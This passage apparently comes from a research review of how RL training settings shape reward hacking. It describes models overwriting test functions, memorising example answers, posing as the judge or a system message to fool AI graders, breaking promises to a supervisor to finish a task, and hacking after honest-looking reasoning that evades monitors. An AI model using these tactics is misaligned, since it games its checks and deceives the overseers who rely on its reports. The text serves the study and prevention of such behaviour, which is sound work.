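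In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach goals, using networks of different depths, and found a way to separate what a network can learn from what it explores. A humanoid robot with a four-layer network fell or threw itself towards the target, while one with 16 layers walked there upright. When a wall stood in the way, a robot with a 64-layer network collapsed on the ground, while one with 256 layers learned to vault over the wall. The task contained no flawed reward, but the results show that network size can change the kind of strategy an agent learns as well as its score.

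To find out why, the researchers let one network collect all the experience and trained two others on it, one deep and one shallow. When the collector was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. When the collector was shallow, both learners did badly. Deeper networks therefore gathered more useful experience and also learned more from it.

The same method would work for the merging task, where a researcher could train small networks on experience from agents that park. If the small networks also learned to park, poor exploration was probably why they had not done so before. If they still merged, the limit would be in how they learn from experience. But the results may depend on the training method. Wang and colleagues used contrastive reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to recognise which future states follow from an action. Agents trained with several of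 the more standard methods gained nothing from more than four layers.

### The best settings change with size

Training networks of different sizes with identical settings can favour one size. In Henderson and colleagues' two-legged runner experiment, for example, each update changed the larger network's policy far more than the smaller one's. Pan and colleagues took most of their settings from existing software but chose the learning rate themselves, and they do not report retuning it for each network size. Some of the difference between their small and large networks could therefore come from how well the learning rate suited each one.

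Batch size raises the same problem. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) trained value-based agents with networks between 256 and 4,096 units wide and batches of between 4 and 4,096 stored steps. Small networks did best with small batches, while large networks benefited from larger ones. This is because these agents learn partly from their own predictions of future reward. A small network makes poor predictions, and a large batch makes it fit them more closely, which harms its predictions elsewhere. Wang and colleagues likewise found that larger batches helped their deep networks but barely helped their shallow ones. So a researcher who varies network size at a single batch size may be measuring which network suits that batch size.

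For language models, the learning rate may be the bigger problem. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied one setting at a time and found that the learning rate affected performance most. Its best value also transferred less reliably from a small model to a larger one than the best values of less influential settings, such as the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Copying settings from one model size to another is therefore riskiest for the learning rate. Çağatan and Zhao used the same learning rate at every size, as did Mahmoud and colleagues.

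Retuning at each size would help, but the researcher has to decide what to tune for. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) retuned at each size for direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The best learning rate was 0.000002 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 0.000004 for one with 3 billion. At every size of Llama model, the best learning rate also depended on which of two combinations of tests made up the final score.

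That choice would matter even more in a study of exploits. Tuning for proxy reward will tend to favour exploits, while tuning for true reward will tend to select against them. Researchers could tune each network size both ways and report both results, with several seeds for each. The studies that tuned settings for different sizes did not look for exploits, and the exploit studies do not report retuning for each size. So Pan and colleagues' small networks might have learned to park with a different learning rate.

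## Does longer training change the strategy, or only spread it?

Training length is easier to study than network size, because engineers can compare checkpoints from a single run. The checkpoints share a starting model, batch size and seed, and differ only in how much training they have had. However, the comparison covers only that run, and a run with another seed might develop differently.

Longer training can give an agent time to find an exploit it had not yet tried, spread an exploit it already uses until nearly every attempt uses it, or replace one strategy with another. Reward curves alone are often not enough to tell which of these happened. In Pan and colleagues' Riverraid experiment, true reward fell with more training, which could mean that the agents switched strategies or that they got better at the one they had.

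### Too little training to find the exploit

An agent that has barely learned anything rarely cheats, because most exploits take some skill. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, for example, uses a small grid puzzle called Camera Dropbox, in which the agent must place a ball in a box in view of a camera. If the agent blocks the camera, it can score twice. After about a million steps of ordinary PPO training, agents hacked the task in 91.5% of attempts and did it as intended in 7.7%.

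MONA, a training method meant to prevent this, stops the agent from planning far ahead and rewards it for actions an overseer approves of. With a perfect overseer and a similar amount of training, agents never hacked the task and completed it as intended 99.9% of the time. Nathan Heath, who wrote the extension, replaced the perfect overseer with simple learned classifiers and trained for only 768 to 3,072 steps. In the best of these runs, at 1,536 steps, the agent also never hacked the task, but it completed it as intended only 11.9% of the time.

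Heath warns that under-training may partly explain the absence of hacking. The software counts environment steps and each attempt can last up to 50 of them, so 1,536 steps may have been as few as 31 attempts. The classifiers are another possible cause, since an agent may learn nothing, good or bad, from a poor overseer. Training an agent with the ordinary reward for the same 1,536 steps would help separate these explanations. If that agent also failed to hack, the short training run would be enough to explain the result. Most of the configurations also had only one seed.

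A hacking rate of zero is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate. The agents with a perfect overseer had learned the task and did not cheat, whereas Heath's agent mostly failed both to do the task and to cheat.

### An exploit that spreads and then levels off

The opposite worry is that a well-trained agent looks honest only because training stopped too soon. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this by doubling the length of some of their runs. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems. The model could earn full reward by solving the problem or by overwriting the function that tested its code. They used 256 answers per update (16 for each of 16 problems) and ran each experiment with ten seeds. They counted a run as hacking if exploits outnumbered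 correct answers or if the model's answers collapsed into nonsense.

The experiment used three equally sized sets of problems. The untrained model solved 20% of the hard set, 38% of the medium set and 49% of the easy set. After 400 updates without monitoring, all ten runs on the hard set were hacking, compared with six of ten on the easy set. Hacking also began about 70 updates later on the easy set.

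When Wong and colleagues continued the easy runs to 800 updates, hacking rates on the test problems barely changed for any seed. The four honest runs stayed honest, although a delay of 70 updates had suggested that they might only need more time. Hacking rates in the other runs had levelled off. Under GRPO, once all 16 answers to a problem use the exploit, none has an advantage over the others, so further training on that problem changes little.

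The four honest runs are harder to interpret. If each had a 40% chance of starting to hack during the extra 400 updates, there would be about a 13% chance that all four stayed honest. Late hacking could therefore be fairly common without appearing in this test. Because of the cost, Wong and colleagues did not extend the runs on harder problems.

The difference between the easy and hard sets, 60% against 100%, is also less certain than it looks. If difficulty had no effect and four of the 20 runs stayed honest by chance, all four would come from the easy set about 4% of the time. But runs with monitors showed the same tendency, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

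GRPO also reinforces a rare exploit less on easier problems, because more honest answers succeed. Suppose a group of 16 answers contains one exploit. If three of the other answers are correct, as might happen on the hard set, the exploit's advantage is about 1.7. If eight of the others are correct, it is about 0.85.

Wong and colleagues found a hint of this in another experiment, which gave partial credit for passing some of the tests. The model discovered the exploit about as early as before, but the exploit took longer to spread. The overall delay was small and not statistically significant. Both experiments changed the task or its reward, so they do not show an effect of training configuration, but they rule out training length as the main reason the easy runs hacked less.

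### Hacking that retreats and returns

In other runs, the strategy itself changed. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard programming problems. As in the previous experiment, the models could rewrite the tests, and no prompt encouraged them to.

Both models tried to cheat from the start, but for about the first ten updates their attempts mostly failed because they wrote new tests that their own faulty solutions could not pass. Between about updates 10 and 25, they largely stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems, but solved few. From about update 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with versions that any solution would pass, and this strategy took over. The pattern appeared with all five seeds for each model.

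The model was mostly honest at update 20 but was cheating at update 40, so an engineer who tested only the earlier checkpoint would have missed the change. Only the later kind of cheating earned the full reward, a difference that a simple count of rewritten tests would not show.

Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to cheating because honest work earned too little reward. When they switched to easy and medium problems, Phi kept solving them and did not return to cheating during the run. Llama, which solved fewer problems, still returned to cheating. They also limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10. Lower limits shortened the honest period in both models.

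The limit changed only which answers the update used, not the problems or the scoring rule. It was therefore a change in training configuration, although one no engineer would normally choose, and it changed when the successful exploit took over. Wu and Tang also suggest that the honest period helped the models cheat better by teaching them what a passing answer looks like, but their experiments do not test this. The models might have found the better exploit just as soon by continuing to vary their early attempts.

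A better strategy can also replace an earlier one when no exploit is available. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In one version, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of attempts and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent went through three phases. In the first two, its network responded mainly to positions where the cheese was above the mouse or to its left. In the third, the network also responded strongly to cheese in other directions, and the agent's behaviour became close to optimal.

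Elliott and colleagues explain such changes with a trade-off between reward and complexity. Let *G* be a strategy's regret, meaning how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible, and let *λ* measure how complex the strategy is for the network. After *n* attempts, an idealised learner prefers the strategy with the lowest

$$F = nG + \lambda \ln n$$

Suppose a simple strategy has a regret of 0.1 and a complexity of 10, and a perfect strategy has a regret of 0 and a complexity of 50. After 1,000 attempts, *F* is 169 for the simple strategy and 345 for the perfect one, so the simple one is favored. After 10,000 attempts, *F* is 1,092 for the simple strategy and 461 for the perfect one, so the perfect one is favored. The switch happens at about 3,200 attempts, even though the task and the reward stay the same.

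The formula describes a learner that considers every possible set of weights, which PPO and GRPO do not do. In the grid experiment, however, spikes in the network's estimated complexity coincided with drops in regret, as expected if the agent was moving from simpler strategies to more complex ones. Elliott and colleagues also found that the network kept changing after its behaviour had essentially settled. Its estimated complexity fell, so late checkpoints differed even though they behaved almost identically.

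### Goals that outlast the training that produced them

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained simulated agents on one goal and then another to study how much of an old strategy remains after further training. The agents moved through small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Each stage lasted 3 million PPO steps. Twelve agents had one stage of training and 96 had two, and a larger set included mazes that also contained an object worth nothing.

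Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs, 100 times each, and some included colours and shapes the agents had never seen. Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, but the choices were fairly consistent. They used some of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

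Agents continued to value the colour and shape of their first goal after the second stage of training, even when the second goal had neither. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the goals could therefore change what agents preferred at the end. This is an effect of training configuration, since the tasks are the same in either order.

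To predict these preferences, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's network, which has 4.8 million parameters, with ten adjustable numbers, one for each colour or shape. An object's value is the sum of the numbers for its features, and the agent is more likely to go to objects with higher values. The method simulates training by adjusting only these numbers, raising the ones that would help the agent reach its goal.

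In symbols, *φ* is a list of 1s and 0s that marks an object's features, *w* holds the ten numbers, and *S* is a table that records how quickly the network learns each feature and how easily it confuses one with another. The object's value *v* and the chance *p* that the agent reaches it when it is the only object are

$$v = \phi \cdot S w, \qquad p = \frac{e^{v}}{1 + e^{v}}$$

Simulated training increases the sum of *p* and a small bonus, weighted by *τ*, for keeping some randomness in the agent's choices. Training stops changing the numbers when the goal's value reaches 1/*τ*.

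Suppose that value is 4, and that the network learns all features equally fast and never confuses them. Training on a red cross raises "red" and "cross" from 0 to 2 each. If the next goal is a red diamond, it already has a value of 2 because it is red, so training adds only 2 more, split equally between "red" and "diamond".

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
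| Red diamond only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In the third row, the agent's latest goal was a diamond, but it still values crosses more. It would choose a black cross over a black diamond about 73% of the time. More training on the red diamond would not correct this, because the agent already reaches it reliably and nothing lowers the value of "cross".

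Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers, making up the table *S* and two other settings, to the observed preferences of all 298 agents in the larger set. When they fitted these numbers only to agents with one stage of training, the method still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that used only the last stage did worse, so the earlier training mattered.

The evidence about order is weaker. A version that treated both stages as simultaneous predicted the results nearly as well as the full method, which suggests that order accounts for only a small part of the variation. The general patterns rest on many agents, but each agent had only one seed, so any single reversal of order could be partly luck. All the agents used PPO and the same type of network in simple mazes, and none of the goals was an exploit. If exploits behave like these goals, an agent that learns one early might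 keep it after engineers fix the loophole, and use it wherever later training does not discourage it.

### Growing attention to the grader in o3

In the o3 experiment mentioned earlier, Højmark and colleagues studied a broader trait over a much larger training run. They tested four checkpoints to measure how much each one's behaviour depended on what it believed its grader rewarded. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt might make a capable model suspect a test, so they changed the checkpoints' beliefs by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos.

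One set of documents might claim that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones, while another set would claim the reverse. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set and compared the code the copies wrote. They needed two parties with opposite preferences because a model trained only on the grader's preference might generalize it to everyone else.

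If *R*<sub>1</sub> is how often the model uses a style when it believes the grader prefers it, and *R*<sub>2</sub> is how often it does so when it believes the other party prefers it, the gap is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues used three choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. This required 36 trained copies of each checkpoint.

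Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap between the grader and each other party grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps between pairs that did not include the grader changed much less, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to any stated preference. The increase in the grader gaps was clear on two of the four main tests and smaller or mixed on the other two.

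The result was more worrying in an honesty test where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap *Δ* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

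The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it had seen any of the documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing the task did not make it much more dishonest. The opposite belief had a large effect and nearly stopped it from breaking its promise. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar difference between the checkpoints.

Højmark and colleagues considered two other explanations for the trend: that later checkpoints absorb the documents better, or that they recall them more often because they reason for longer. They concluded that neither explained it. But all four checkpoints came from one run, so the study can't show how much the trend would vary between seeds. It also can't separate the effect of longer training from the effect of the tasks the model practised between checkpoints. With only four checkpoints, a gradual rise is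 hard to distinguish from a few sudden ones.

### Why the effect might be missing in Olmo 3

In December 2026, during a training course, vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The general method was the same, but vigji compared checkpoints from before and after the whole reinforcement-learning stage, while Højmark and colleagues compared stages within one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. The two models also had different training tasks and graders, and probably very different amounts of reinforcement learning. If reward-seeking grows only after a long period of training, Olmo 3 may not have been trained for long enough.

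The training on the documents also differed. Højmark and colleagues updated all of o3's weights, while vigji trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model that otherwise stays fixed. Adapters might instil a belief less firmly and so hide a real effect, but the method can still work with them. Højmark and colleagues used adapters on another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, and compared the original with a version trained to cheat. On a choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the version trained to cheat. The same comparison with Kimi K2.5 gave 2 and 15 points, so how well the method detects reward-seeking may depend on the model.

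Longer training did change Olmo's behaviour in another respect. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* (2026) compared two versions of Olmo that had the same starting model and the same training data at every stage. Olmo 3.1, which had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, said roughly twice as often that it might be under evaluation. Earlier in Olmo's training, this habit had grown when the model learned from example answers and nearly disappeared when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers, then returned during reinforcement learning.

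This does not contradict vigji's result, because noticing a test is different from trying to please a grader. The two versions offer an unusually clean comparison, since they differ in little besides the length of training. Applying the document method to both would show whether three more weeks of reinforcement learning also made Olmo more responsive to its grader.

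## What happens when a language model's training recipe is varied one part at a time?

Researchers can test what one setting does by changing only that setting and repeating the training with several seeds. Deng and colleagues did this across 325 training runs of language models that learn to cheat at programming. The runs show a good deal about what makes cheating start earlier or later, but much less about which kind of cheating a model learns.

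### Two loopholes and 33 recipes

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, using GRPO on medium and hard exercises from the programming website LeetCode. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed either the full set of tests or a weaker check. The weaker check was the loophole, since it let a model earn full points without solving the exercise.

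The first environment had 992 exercises and let the model write its own version of the function that tests its answer, much as in Wong and colleagues' experiment. The second had 950 exercises, and its weaker check ran only the examples printed in the prompt, so the model could memorise their answers. The first environment accounts for 305 of the runs and 31 of the 33 recipes.

A detector labeled every answer correct, hacking or other. In the first environment, hacking includes failed attempts to rig the tests as well as working programs that came with rigged tests. A run can therefore pass the 50% threshold that defines onset while many of its programs still work. In the second environment, an answer counts as hacking only if it passes every printed example and fails every other test.

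The standard recipe used 16 exercises per update, 16 answers per exercise and a learning rate of 0.00007. In the first environment, runs of the larger model lasted 193 updates on average.

### Learning rate, answers per prompt and prompt order

With a learning rate of 0.00003, the larger model apparently never reached onset. All ten runs with this recipe seem to have the same recorded onset, which would be an unlikely coincidence unless they all stayed below the threshold and were assigned the final update as their onset. Slower learning could explain this. If learning speed is proportional to the learning rate, a run that would reach onset at update 100 with the standard rate would need about 233 updates with the lower one, more than the average run lasted.

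Raising the number of answers per prompt from 16 to 32 or 64 can make onset earlier. This fits the earlier arithmetic, which showed that larger groups are more likely to contain a rare exploit. But each update still used 16 exercises, so the batch grew from 256 answers to as many as 1,024, and the experiment can't separate the effect of larger groups from that of larger batches. Training on four exercises per update with 64 answers each would help separate them, because the batch would stay at 256 answers.

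Onset is measured in updates, and larger groups use more answers per update. A run with 64 answers per prompt uses as many answers in one update as a run with 16 uses in four. With larger groups, hacking could therefore begin after fewer updates but more total answers.

The order of the exercises also affected the timing of onset. Engineers often train on easy problems before hard ones, but in these runs that order led to earlier onset than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard exercises until late in training, when few correct answers compete with the exploit. Wong and colleagues also found more hacking on hard problems, but they gave different models different problems. Here only the order of the exercises changed, so the effect comes from the training configuration.

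### Why a higher starting rate does not always mean an earlier onset

A model that already cheats fairly often before training might be expected to reach onset sooner. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) found roughly this pattern in a simpler task. The AI company trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded the use of one word, then repeated the experiment with different words.

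| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Updates until half of stories contain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Even "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when training stopped at 100 updates, so an exploit that is rare at first can still become common. The lowest starting rates are imprecise, though. All six percentages fit whole-number counts out of 640 stories, which would mean that "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. A single appearance in 640 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.004% to 0.9%.

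Prime Intellect used the same model and task for every word, so the runs differed mainly in their starting rate. The starting policies that Deng and colleagues compared could also differ in how well they solved the exercises. GRPO reinforces a rare hack more strongly when few other answers are correct, so a policy that hacks half as often as another but rarely solves the exercises could reach onset first.

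The starting rate can also measure the wrong behaviour. In the environment with printed examples, many of the answers that passed only the examples were ordinary failed attempts. Deliberately memorised answers were much rarer but eventually dominated. A starting rate that included both would be a poor guide to how fast the memorised answers would spread.

Task difficulty also affected how soon the hack appeared in the word experiments. With "silver" as the rewarded word and a list of writing rules as the official task, half of the answers contained the word after 58 updates. When the model had to satisfy every rule to earn any credit for the task, this took 38 updates. When only the easiest rule counted, it took 47, so a very easy task also sped up the hack. This differs from the results on easy programming problems, where the rewards worked differently. The secret word earned a bonus on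 top of the task score, so once every answer followed the rule, using the word was the only way left to increase the reward. On LeetCode, an honest solution already earned full reward, so cheating on a problem the model could solve added nothing.

### How cheating on one problem spreads to others

Training on one exercise changes what a model does on others, because the same weights handle all of them. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) isolated this effect in a network of about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. The network learned 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the grader accepted the correct product and one particular wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64, while keeping the grader's overall error rate the same.

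A simplified calculation shows why sharing matters. Let *V* be the share of the model's attempts that earn a reward of 1, and *u* the share of problems on which the grader accepts a certain wrong answer. Where the grader accepts it, the answer earns 1 − *V* more than average. Where the grader rejects it, the answer earns *V* less than average. If the model gives this answer equally often on every problem, and learning carries over equally between problems, the average push is

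$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

If the model succeeds on 40% of attempts, a wrong answer that works on 60% of problems becomes more common and one that works on 20% becomes rarer. As the model improves, its success rate *V* rises, so the same wrong answer can become more common early in training and rarer later. An exploit that works on every problem, such as replacing the test function, does not become rarer as *V* rises.

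The experiment showed the same tendency. Before training, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. After training, the share was 2.5% when each wrong answer worked on only one problem and 16% when a single wrong answer worked on all of them. The 16% is an average over ten seeds, which ranged from 2% to 56%. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, so that nothing learned on one problem could carry over to another, sharing a wrong answer across problems made almost no difference.

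The learning rate then determined whether the exploit took over. With the wrong answer that worked everywhere, training at a learning rate of 0.001 raised the share of rewarded answers that were wrong by about 3 percentage points. Training at 0.003 raised it by 60 points, with an increase in all ten runs. Runs at both rates were earning almost the maximum reward by the end, so more training would probably have done little to close the gap. The LeetCode runs show that a lower learning rate can delay an exploit, and this result suggests that it can also change what the model has learned by the end of training. But this evidence comes from a tiny network with planted errors, and larger models may behave differently.

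Li and colleagues also varied the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which engineers sometimes use to limit reward hacking. A strong penalty made results worse when each wrong answer worked on only one problem. Without it, training nearly eliminated these errors and accuracy reached 97.8%. With it, the errors stayed at their starting level and accuracy was 82.1%.

In larger models, this penalty did not reliably prevent hacking. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming contest problems. The prompt described the available hacks and asked the model not to use them. The researchers set the penalty to 0, 0.005 or 0.02, and every model learned to hack at most of these settings.

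The penalty may instead affect how easily a monitor can detect the hacking. With the higher penalty, models more often reasoned as if they were solving the problem honestly and then hacked anyway. A monitor that reads the reasoning would miss these cases. Golechha and colleagues present the link with the penalty as tentative, and 12 combinations of model and penalty are too few to establish it.

### Simulating a training run

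Testing each recipe with real runs is expensive. One run of the 4-billion-parameter model took about 49 GPU-hours, so five runs for each of eight recipes would take nearly 2,000. Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator that tracks three probabilities for each exercise instead of billions of weights. It works as follows:

1. Sample the untrained model on every exercise, 1,024 times each in the first environment, and record how often it is correct, hacks or does something else.
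2. Take the exercises that the recipe schedules for the next update, and draw the planned number of answers at random from their current probabilities.
3. Score each simulated answer against the others for the same exercise, as GRPO does.
4. Use these scores to adjust the probabilities for all the exercises, including those outside the batch, and return to step 2.

Repeating the whole simulation 100 times gives a range of possible onsets for the recipe.

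The simulator stores each probability as log-odds relative to the "other" category. Training changes these log-odds by an offset Δ, which starts at zero. Leaving out a term that smooths the changes over time, each update is

$$\Delta_{t+1} = (1 + \eta A_t)\,\Delta_t + \eta\, b_t$$

where *η* is the learning rate. The term *A<sub>t</sub>* strengthens or weakens the changes that training has already made, and *b<sub>t</sub>* adds new ones. Both depend on the answers in the current batch.

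Suppose the model starts by solving an exercise 9% of the time and hacking it 1% of the time. If training adds 3 to the log-odds of hacking and changes nothing else, the hacking rate rises to about 17%. If it adds 5, the rate rises to 60%.

The simulator calculates *A<sub>t</sub>* and *b<sub>t</sub>* from short lists of numbers that describe how strongly each behaviour on each exercise influences the others and how strongly it responds to them. Deng and colleagues fitted these numbers to ten real runs of the smaller model, all with the same recipe. They then predicted the onset under eight recipes for the larger model, which is nearly seven times the size, replacing only the starting probabilities and the recipe details. The fitted numbers still worked, which suggests that model size affects onset largely through what the model does on each exercise before training.

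### How accurate the predictions were

Deng and colleagues trained the larger model ten times with each of the eight recipes. They randomly split each recipe's ten runs into two groups of five, then compared how well the simulator and the median onset of one group predicted the median onset of the other. They repeated the split 100 times. The errors below are percentages of the observed median.

| Prompt order | Learning rate | Answers per prompt | Simulator's error | Error of five real runs |
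| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random order A | 0.00003 | 16 | 0% | 0% |
| Random order A | 0.00007 | 32 | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| Random order A | 0.00007 | 64 | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Random order B | 0.00007 | 16 | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order C | 0.00007 | 16 | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most often hacked first | 0.00007 | 16 | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most often hacked last | 0.00007 | 16 | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest first | 0.00007 | 16 | 9.5% | 8.8% |
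| **Average** | | | **11.3%** | **23.5%** |

The simulator also ranked the recipes by onset more accurately than five real runs did. Its rank correlation with the real order was 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the five runs, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The recipe with the low learning rate makes both methods look more accurate, because it is easy to predict that nothing happens before the end of training. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the five runs.

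A simulator can outperform real training runs here because five runs are a small sample. The median onsets of two groups of five runs with the same recipe differed by 23.5% on average, and by more than 40% for two of the recipes. A researcher who trains five models with each of two recipes could easily mistake a gap of that size for an effect of the recipe.

The simulator's 11.3% error is also about as small as this test could show. Even a prediction equal to the average onset of all ten runs would miss each group's average by half the 23.5% difference between the groups, or about 11.8%. Medians don't follow this rule exactly, but they should come close.

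The simulator was barely better than five real runs at predicting early onsets. Deng and colleagues also predicted the update by which one run in five would reach onset, using an error score that penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. The simulator scored 0.079 and the five real runs scored 0.083, where lower is better. These early runs matter most to an engineer who wants to stop training before hacking begins.

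The ten small runs behind the simulator took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model take, not counting the sampling before training. In the first environment, that sampling produced 1,024 answers to each of 992 exercises, or about a million answers, roughly 20 times as many as a standard run of the larger model generates. Generating answers takes less compute than training on them, and one set of samples can be reused for every recipe that starts from the same model, but someone testing only a few recipes saves little compute.

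### Choosing an order that delays hacking

Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to look for safer prompt orders. They designed several orders by hand to delay hacking, picked the four that looked best in simulation, and trained real models with them. On average, these models took nearly twice as many updates (96.6% more) to reach onset as models trained with four ordinary orders: random, easiest first, most often hacked first, and most often hacked last. Before onset, their share of correct answers without hacking was also 4.7% higher in relative terms, so the delay did not come from learning less.

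The simulator's contribution to the delay is unclear. The designers were already trying to delay hacking, and the orders they rejected might have delayed it nearly as much. Training with a few of those rejected orders would show how much the selection added. Across all eight orders they trained with, the simulated and real onsets of hacking had a rank correlation of 0.79, so the predictions were at least informative.

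The fitted numbers can also show which exercises spread hacking to others. In the environment with printed examples, the exercise with the strongest influence was to count the ways to colour a grid. One answer returned memorised results for the three grids in the examples and zero for every other grid. Rewarding that answer teaches the model a habit that works on any exercise with printed examples.

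These results don't show which exploit a model would choose if it had several, because each environment contained only one loophole and all the ways of using it fell into the same category. Two recipes with the same onset could have produced different kinds of rigged test, and neither the detector's labels nor the simulator would distinguish them.

### Training on a fifth of the problems

The number of distinct training problems may also affect how fast hacking develops. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution and supplied the reward. The trained model learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments posing as the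 judge or another participant.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a random fifth of the training problems and no other changes. The same pattern developed faster. Reward rose more quickly on the training problems, but on new problems it rose more slowly after an initial period, and accuracy was worse. A random fifth contains the same kinds of problem as the full set, so this is closer to a configuration change than most prompt changes are.

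Kenton and colleagues also trained models with a reward for the correct final answer instead of the judge's opinion. Training on fewer problems hurt these models' performance on new problems much more than it hurt the models rewarded by the judge. The researchers conclude that persuading a judge generalises more easily than solving mathematics, perhaps because the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem while mathematical skills are more specific. This fits the multiplication experiment, in which a wrong answer spread most when the grader accepted it everywhere.

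The same study's main result is harder to interpret because the training recipe changed along with the method being tested. When a second player criticised each solution before the judge decided, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. But these runs also had a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. The LeetCode runs suggest that a lower learning rate can delay hacking by itself. Criticism probably did help, because accuracy on new problems also peaked higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%, which slower learning would not obviously explain. Training the model without a critic at the same low learning rate would show how much of the delay came from the criticism.

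## What decides which loophole a run exploits first?

The LeetCode experiments could not show which exploit a model picks when several are available, as they often are with AI graders. Lyu and colleagues measured the flaws of seven such graders before training and found that a model usually first exploits the flaw that earns the most rewards early on. How much a flaw earns depends on how often the model already gives the kind of flawed answer it lets through and how often the grader accepts that answer.

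### Fourteen kinds of flawed answer

The policy was a small language model answering maths questions, and an AI grader supplied its only reward. The seven graders ranged from 0.5 to 35 billion parameters. At least three accepted two or more kinds of flawed answer on more than 60% of problems, while the strictest, xVerify, accepted each of the 14 kinds on at most 0.4%.

All 14 kinds skip the mathematics. Some are empty, such as a lone symbol, random characters or an opening phrase with no reasoning after it. Others assert that the answer is correct, sometimes with a claim of authority or the promise of a proof. A few try to influence the grader directly, for instance by posing as a system message. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compiled 13 of the 14 in *From Accuracy to Robustness* after a model they were training discovered two of them by itself.

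The untrained policy gave such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, too few for any exploit to take hold in a short run. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with flawed ones. Each kind of flawed answer made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the shares rotated across three seeds so that each kind had every share once. This let them vary how often the policy gave flawed answers without changing the grader.

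The 36 main runs each lasted 300 updates. Twenty-four covered every combination of four graders, two problem sets (hard and easy) and three seeds. The original policy had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts, and each easy problem five to seven times. Nine more runs used the other three graders on hard problems, and the last three were controls with no flawed examples in the fine-tuning data.

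### When the less accepted answer wins

Counted per update, the exposure of a flawed answer is the number of answers *N* times its propensity *p* times the grader's acceptance rate *a*:

$$\text{exposure} = N\,p\,a$$

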